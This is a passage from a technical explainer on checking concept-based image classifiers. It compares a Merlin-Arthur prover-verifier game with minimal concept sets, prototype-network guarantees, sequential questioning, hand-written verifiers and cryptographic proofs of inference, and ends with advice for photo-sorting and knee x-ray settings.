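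## Other checks that can replace or accompany the game

Merlin always sends the same number of concepts, so a certificate can include some that made no difference to Arthur's answer. Merlin can also send a code, and the game relies on a trained verifier and can't show which model made a particular decision. Other methods each address one of these problems, under their own assumptions.

### Minimal sets of concepts

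Research on formal explanations defines two kinds of explanation. An abductive explanation is a set of features whose current values guarantee the model's label, however the other features change. A contrastive explanation is a set of features whose values can be changed to alter the label while all other features stay the same. Both sets must be minimal, meaning that no proper subset has the same property, though a different set may be smaller.

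Take the scene from the running example, with four concepts present: "small cube", "small metal sphere", "large cylinder" and "grey object". Suppose that a classifier names the example's class whenever it receives "small cube" together with "small metal sphere" or "grey object". There are 16 ways to keep some of the four concepts and erase the rest:

| Concepts kept, with or without "large cylinder" | Number of sets | Same label? |
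|---|---|---|
| No "small cube" | 8 | No |
| "Small cube" alone | 2 | No |
| "Small cube" and "small metal sphere" | 2 | Yes |
| "Small cube" and "grey object" | 2 | Yes |
| All three | 2 | Yes |

The abductive explanations are {small cube, small metal sphere} and {small cube, grey object}. The contrastive ones are {small cube} and {small metal sphere, grey object}. "Large cylinder" is in none of them, so it had no influence on this decision. Every abductive explanation must share a concept with every contrastive one. Otherwise, the label could change while all the concepts in a set that guarantees it stayed the same.

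The set {small cube, grey object} correctly explains the classifier, but it may be poor evidence of the scene's true class. If only 30% of the scenes that contain both belong to the class, the set has a precision of 30%, and Morgana could use it to fool the classifier on the other 70%. By contrast, when its assumptions hold, the Merlin-Arthur bound guarantees that Merlin's certificates are informative about the true label on average, but they may include concepts that Arthur didn't need.

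An auditor could find unneeded concepts by shortening NCV's certificates. A certificate of 12 codes has 4,096 subsets, which take a few milliseconds to test at a million per second. A certificate of 32 phrases has 4.3 billion subsets, which take about 72 minutes per image at the same rate. Removing one phrase at a time until any further removal would change the answer takes at most 528 tests, but it can miss a pair of phrases that can only be removed together. Arthur never trained on shorter certificates and may abstain just because the input is unfamiliar.

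### Erasing concepts from an existing model

In *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models*, Canizales, Gopinath and colleagues (2026) search for such sets in ordinary image networks, which have no concept layer. A linear map translates the network's internal vector into CLIP's space, where each phrase has a direction. The method erases some concepts there and translates the result back, and the last part of the network then classifies it.

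The researchers compare three ways to erase concepts, one of them new. With *z* for the image vector and the concept vectors as the columns of *C*, the new one computes

*r* = *z* − *C*(*C*ᵀ*C*)<sup>+</sup>(*C*ᵀ*z* − *t*),

where *t* lists the desired concept scores: zero for erased concepts and the original score for the others. The result is the vector closest to *z* that has these scores, if one exists.

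Proving that two concepts out of 300 determine the label would mean testing every combination of the other 298. Canizales and colleagues avoid this by assuming monotonicity: restoring an erased concept never moves the label away from the original one. One test with the other 298 concepts erased is then enough. They report evidence for the assumption in their models, but counting rules can break it. In the toy task where class one means "exactly one blue shape", an image with two blue shapes belongs to class two. It stays in class two when both shapes are erased, so the empty set would pass the single test as a complete explanation, even though restoring just one of the shapes changes the label.

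The experiments covered five models, using photographs of animals and objects, satellite images, and 150 to 300 concepts. Each test used a group of images that a model had classified correctly or confused in the same way. Individual images had many explanations, and one search found an average of 548 abductive explanations per correctly classified image of a car. But in each of the four groups reported in detail, at least one way of erasing concepts produced five or fewer explanations that together covered every image in the group. Explanations with one or two concepts usually covered more images than longer ones.

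Some explanations reveal a reliance on background. "Harbour" was enough to classify some ships, and "forest" was enough for some deer. Other explanations are baffling, such as "fairy" and "coal" for satellite images of crops. The fault may lie in the model, the linear map or the erasure. Canizales and colleagues suspect that the maps are at fault for VGG-19, an older image network whose explanations looked least plausible.

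Erasure also leaves behind information that the named concepts don't cover. The directions of 300 concepts span at most 300 dimensions, so if the CLIP vector has 512 entries, the new method leaves at least 212 dimensions intact even when it erases every concept. A set of concepts that seems sufficient may be sufficient only in combination with the information that remains.

### Formal guarantees for prototype networks

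Soria, Chihani and colleagues (2025), in *Formal Abductive Latent Explanations for Prototype-Based Networks*, get a guarantee without assuming monotonicity, but for a simpler kind of model. A prototype network compares parts of an image with stored parts of training images, called prototypes. A linear layer then turns the similarities into class scores. The usual explanation lists the most similar prototypes, and an example with two species of penguin shows how it can mislead:

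| Prototype | Weight for "emperor" | Weight for "royal" | Similarity, image 1 | Similarity, image 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emperor beak | 10 | 0 | 1 | 6 |
| Emperor neck patch | 10 | 0 | 3 | 7 |
| Black back, white belly | 7 | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| Royal beak | 0 | 10 | 8 | 8 |
| Royal crests | 0 | 15 | 2 | 2 |
| **Score, emperor / royal** | | | **47 / 115** | **137 / 115** |

The royal beak is the most similar prototype in both images, with a similarity of 8. But the network labels the first image "royal" and the second "emperor", so "it has a royal beak" can't be a sufficient reason for either label.

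Soria and colleagues add prototypes to the list until the label holds even in the worst case. Suppose the list for the first image contains the royal beak at 8 and the neck patch at 3. Every unlisted similarity must be between 0 and 3. "Emperor" does best when the emperor beak and the black back are each at 3 and the crests are at 0. It then scores 81 and "royal" scores 95, so the two listed prototypes guarantee the label for every image that matches them.

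Trained networks need much longer lists. The guaranteed list averaged 41 prototypes on CIFAR-10, 239 on birds and 897 on CIFAR-100, while these networks commonly show about ten. A method that also uses the distances between prototypes reduced the CIFAR-10 average to 8.7. But on birds it needed over 10,000 pairs of a prototype and an image location, and all 98,000 for misclassified birds. Another version exceeded its two-day time limit on some higher-resolution datasets. Soria and colleagues accept that explanations with thousands of entries are too long for people to use. The worst-case calculation also relies on a linear final layer, so it can't be applied directly to Arthur.

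### Asking one question at a time

Merlin can send a code because he sees the whole encoding before selecting from it. Variational information pursuit, from *Variational Information Pursuit for Interpretable Predictions* (Chattopadhyay, Chan and colleagues, 2023), removes this opportunity. One network chooses the next question about the image, but it sees only the earlier answers, not the image. Another network predicts the label from the answers.

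With *q*(*X*) for the answer to question *q* about image *X*, and *Y* for the label, the ideal choices are

*q*<sub>1</sub> = argmax<sub>q</sub> I(*q*(*X*); *Y*)

*q*<sub>k+1</sub> = argmax<sub>q</sub> I(*q*(*X*); *Y* | the first *k* answers).

Each question is the one expected to reduce the remaining uncertainty most. If boats, islands, buses and mugs are equally common, "Is there water?" provides 1 bit of information by separating the boats and islands from the rest. "Is there a hull?" picks out only the boats and provides 0.81 bits, so the water question comes first. The hull question then provides 1 bit if the answer was "yes" but nothing if it was "no", in which case "Are there wheels?" is the better choice. Questioning stops after a fixed number of questions, when the predicted probability of one class is high enough, or when new answers hardly change the prediction.

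Calculating the mutual information directly is slow. On handwritten digits, an earlier version took 47 seconds per question, while the trained networks took 0.11 seconds. Chattopadhyay and colleagues train both networks so that the prediction is as accurate as possible after one more answer, and they prove that a perfect solution always chooses the most informative question. In one example, the system needed 14 questions about a bird's attributes to identify a Laysan albatross with over 99% confidence.

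Since the answers determine every question, the choice of questions can't carry extra information about the image. Accuracy alone therefore gives a lower bound on how informative the answers are, without the unknown quantities κ and α. On CIFAR-100, the method reached an accuracy of about 60% after seven patches. With 100 equally common classes, an error rate of 40% leaves at most 3.6 bits of uncertainty by the formula used earlier for cooperative information, so the patches provide at least 3.0 of the 6.6 bits needed to identify the class. This calculation assumes that the test-set accuracy of 60% holds for the whole distribution.

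Turan and colleagues stress that the 60% can't be compared directly with NCV's 83%. A fairer test would give both methods the same CLIP scores. *Variational Information Pursuit with Large Language and Multimodal Models for Interpretable Predictions* (2023) extends information pursuit and already comes close to this setting, with GPT-3 writing the questions and CLIP answering them.

The method still accepts shortcuts, and leaky answers can reveal more than the concept names suggest. It can also start poorly when concepts matter only in combination. In the toy XOR task with a single shape, neither "Is it orange?" nor "Is it square?" gives any information about the label by itself. A system that stops when no single question looks useful would therefore stop before asking anything.

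### A verifier written by hand

The methods so far either explain a trained network or use one as the judge. Classical interactive proofs instead have a verifier specified in advance and analysed mathematically. A computer can check this analysis. For example, *Formal Verification of the Sumcheck Protocol* (2024) uses the proof assistant Isabelle to check it for a well-known protocol.

Amit and colleagues introduced self-proving models, which apply this idea to machine learning. As Zhang, Foster and Sedoc describe them, the trained model must convince a fixed, hand-written program that each of its answers is correct. Soundness holds against every prover, including a badly trained or dishonest model. Training affects only how often the model convinces the program.

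Freivalds' check of a matrix product is an example of such a program. To test the claim that *AB* = *C*, it picks a random vector *r* of zeros and ones and compares *A*(*Br*) with *Cr*, which is much faster than multiplying the matrices. If the claim is false, the results differ with probability at least one half. After 20 random vectors, a false claim has less than a one-in-a-million chance of passing.

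The check is possible because "correct product" has an exact definition, which image labels rarely have. The blue-plus task of Anil and colleagues is an exception, since a program can check whether the five pixels of the plus are blue at the position the prover names. Nobody knows how to write a comparable pixel test for "coffee mug".

A hand-written verifier is feasible when an encoder supplies discrete concepts and the rule is known. In the running example, Merlin could point to two objects, and a program could look up their sizes, shapes and materials. No prover could then make the program accept an encoding that breaks the rule. But the encoding itself could still be false. When Schmalwasser and colleagues applied the correct rule to badly learned concepts, accuracy fell as low as 4%.

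Merlin's selection also adds little in such a system, because it mainly saves time for human readers, and a program can read all 64 codes almost instantly. For rules with "not" or "exactly one", as in COCOLogic, the program has to read the full list anyway, because a few selected concepts can't show that nothing else is present.

### Proving which model made the decision

None of these checks would stop a company from showing an auditor one classifier and using another on real applicants. Cryptographic proofs of inference are designed for this problem. The company publishes a commitment, a short digital fingerprint that ties the company to one set of weights. It then supplies a proof with each output that the committed model produced that output from the given input. Zero-knowledge versions do this without revealing the weights.

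According to *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (2026), zkCNN, a proof system for image networks, should prevent a dishonest company from producing an accepted proof for a prediction that differs from the committed model's prediction on that image. zkCNN also offers proofs of a model's accuracy, but its designers never defined security for them, so it is unclear what those proofs formally guarantee.

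*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) reports that generating a full proof typically takes at least 1,000 times as much work as the computation itself, and that one system needs about 15 minutes for a language model with 13 billion parameters. The proofs can be small, though. *NanoZK* (2026) proves each layer of a language model separately and in parallel, and each layer's proof is a few kilobytes. But in September 2026, *Beyond Training* (2026) still rated the technology as needing research and development, and none of the four vendors it examined offered it as a product.

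NCV's players, Merlin and Arthur, together have about 16 million weights on ImageNet, roughly 800 times fewer than that language model, so proofs for them should take far less computation. But the proof also has to cover the encoder, because otherwise the company could invent the concept scores and still give a valid proof of what Merlin and Arthur did with them.

Anchuri and colleagues reduce the proving time from minutes to milliseconds by checking only a sample of the computation. The company commits to the value of every unit in the network. The verifier picks a random output unit and checks its value against the values of the units that feed into it. It then picks one of those units at random and repeats the check, continuing back to the input. In experiments with an image network and a language model, the method detected the use of a substantially different model, and several attempts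 to forge the values failed.

Sampling gives a weaker guarantee than a full proof, and the opened values reveal part of the model. Suppose a company runs the right ImageNet classifier but overwrites one of its 1,001 outputs. Each random path has a 1 in 1,001 chance of starting at that output, so the verifier would need about 3,000 paths for a 95% chance of noticing. Always checking the outputs that decide the label would close this gap, but the company could then falsify a unit one layer earlier. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) recommends sampling for services that answer many queries quickly. Repeated queries give the verifier more chances to catch a company that cheats routinely.

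Rounding causes another difficulty. Neural networks use approximate arithmetic, and two machines can get slightly different results from the same model. Most proof systems use exact arithmetic on rounded values, so they prove the output of a rounded version of the model. Das, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Delegating Computation with Approximate Arithmetic*, instead designed an interactive proof in which both sides may round. For a true result *C*(*x*), a claimed result *y* and two limits Δ<sub>0</sub> < Δ, the verifier

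- accepts an honest prover if |*y* − *C*(*x*)| ≤ Δ<sub>0</sub>, and
- rejects every prover with high probability if |*y* − *C*(*x*)| > Δ.

Between the limits, either answer is possible. For a classifier, such a proof settles the label if the top output leads every other by more than 2Δ. With Δ = 0.01, outputs of 4.20 and 3.10 are far enough apart, but 4.205 and 4.200 are not. NCV has a similar problem at an earlier step, where a tiny rounding difference could swap the 32nd and 33rd phrases in Merlin's ranking and change the certificate. Das and colleagues' result is theoretical and covers computations made up of additions and multiplications, so steps such as selecting the 32 largest scores would need extra work.

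Even a perfect proof of inference shows only that the committed encoder produced the concept scores. It provides no evidence that those scores are correct.

### Choosing a combination

The table matches the checks to the four meanings of "verifiable". It also includes two kinds of test from earlier sections, because none of the alternatives above can replace them.

| Check | Do the scores match the image? | Does the evidence support the true label? | Does the label follow the intended rule? | Did this model make this decision? | What the user has to trust |
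|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison with image-level annotations | Yes, on a sample | No | No | No | The annotators and the sample |
| Images that separate the rule from a shortcut | No | No | Yes, for the shortcuts tested | No | That someone thought of the right shortcuts |
| Prover–verifier game | No | Measured, and proved only under assumptions | No | No | Morgana's strength and a small κ |
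| Minimal concept sets | No | No, they explain the model's output | They can expose a violation | No | The erasure method, or a linear final layer |
| Sequential questions | No | Yes, on average | No | No | The test sample and answers without leakage |
| Hand-written verifier | No | Only if the rule is right | Yes, for the encoding it receives | No | The written rule and the encoder |
| Cryptographic proof | No | No | No | Yes | The cryptography and the published commitment |

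For a low-stakes use, such as an app that sorts holiday photographs, a few hundred labelled images are enough to find the worst concepts. The builder can then use short certificates and count wrong answers on new photographs. If nobody will read the certificates, it makes more sense to skip the game and use the pretrained Arthur, which takes less compute and was about ten points more accurate on ImageNet.

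Grading knee x-rays for surgery needs much more checking. Radiologists should annotate the concepts on each image, and the tests should include x-rays from other hospitals, where the classifier's shortcuts may no longer work. If the radiologists can agree on a written rule from concepts to grade, a simple program should apply it. Otherwise, the game is manageable because there are only 210 ways to select four of ten concepts, so an auditor can try every one on every test image.

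The auditor also needs to know that the hospital uses the tested model. If the supplier deposits the weights with the auditor, the auditor can check this without a cryptographic proof. The hospital can commit to a log of its x-rays and grades, and the auditor can rerun a random sample through the deposited model. If a substitute model changed 1% of the grades, rerunning 300 cases would have about a 95% chance of catching it. Cryptographic proofs are justified when the supplier won't show the weights to anyone.
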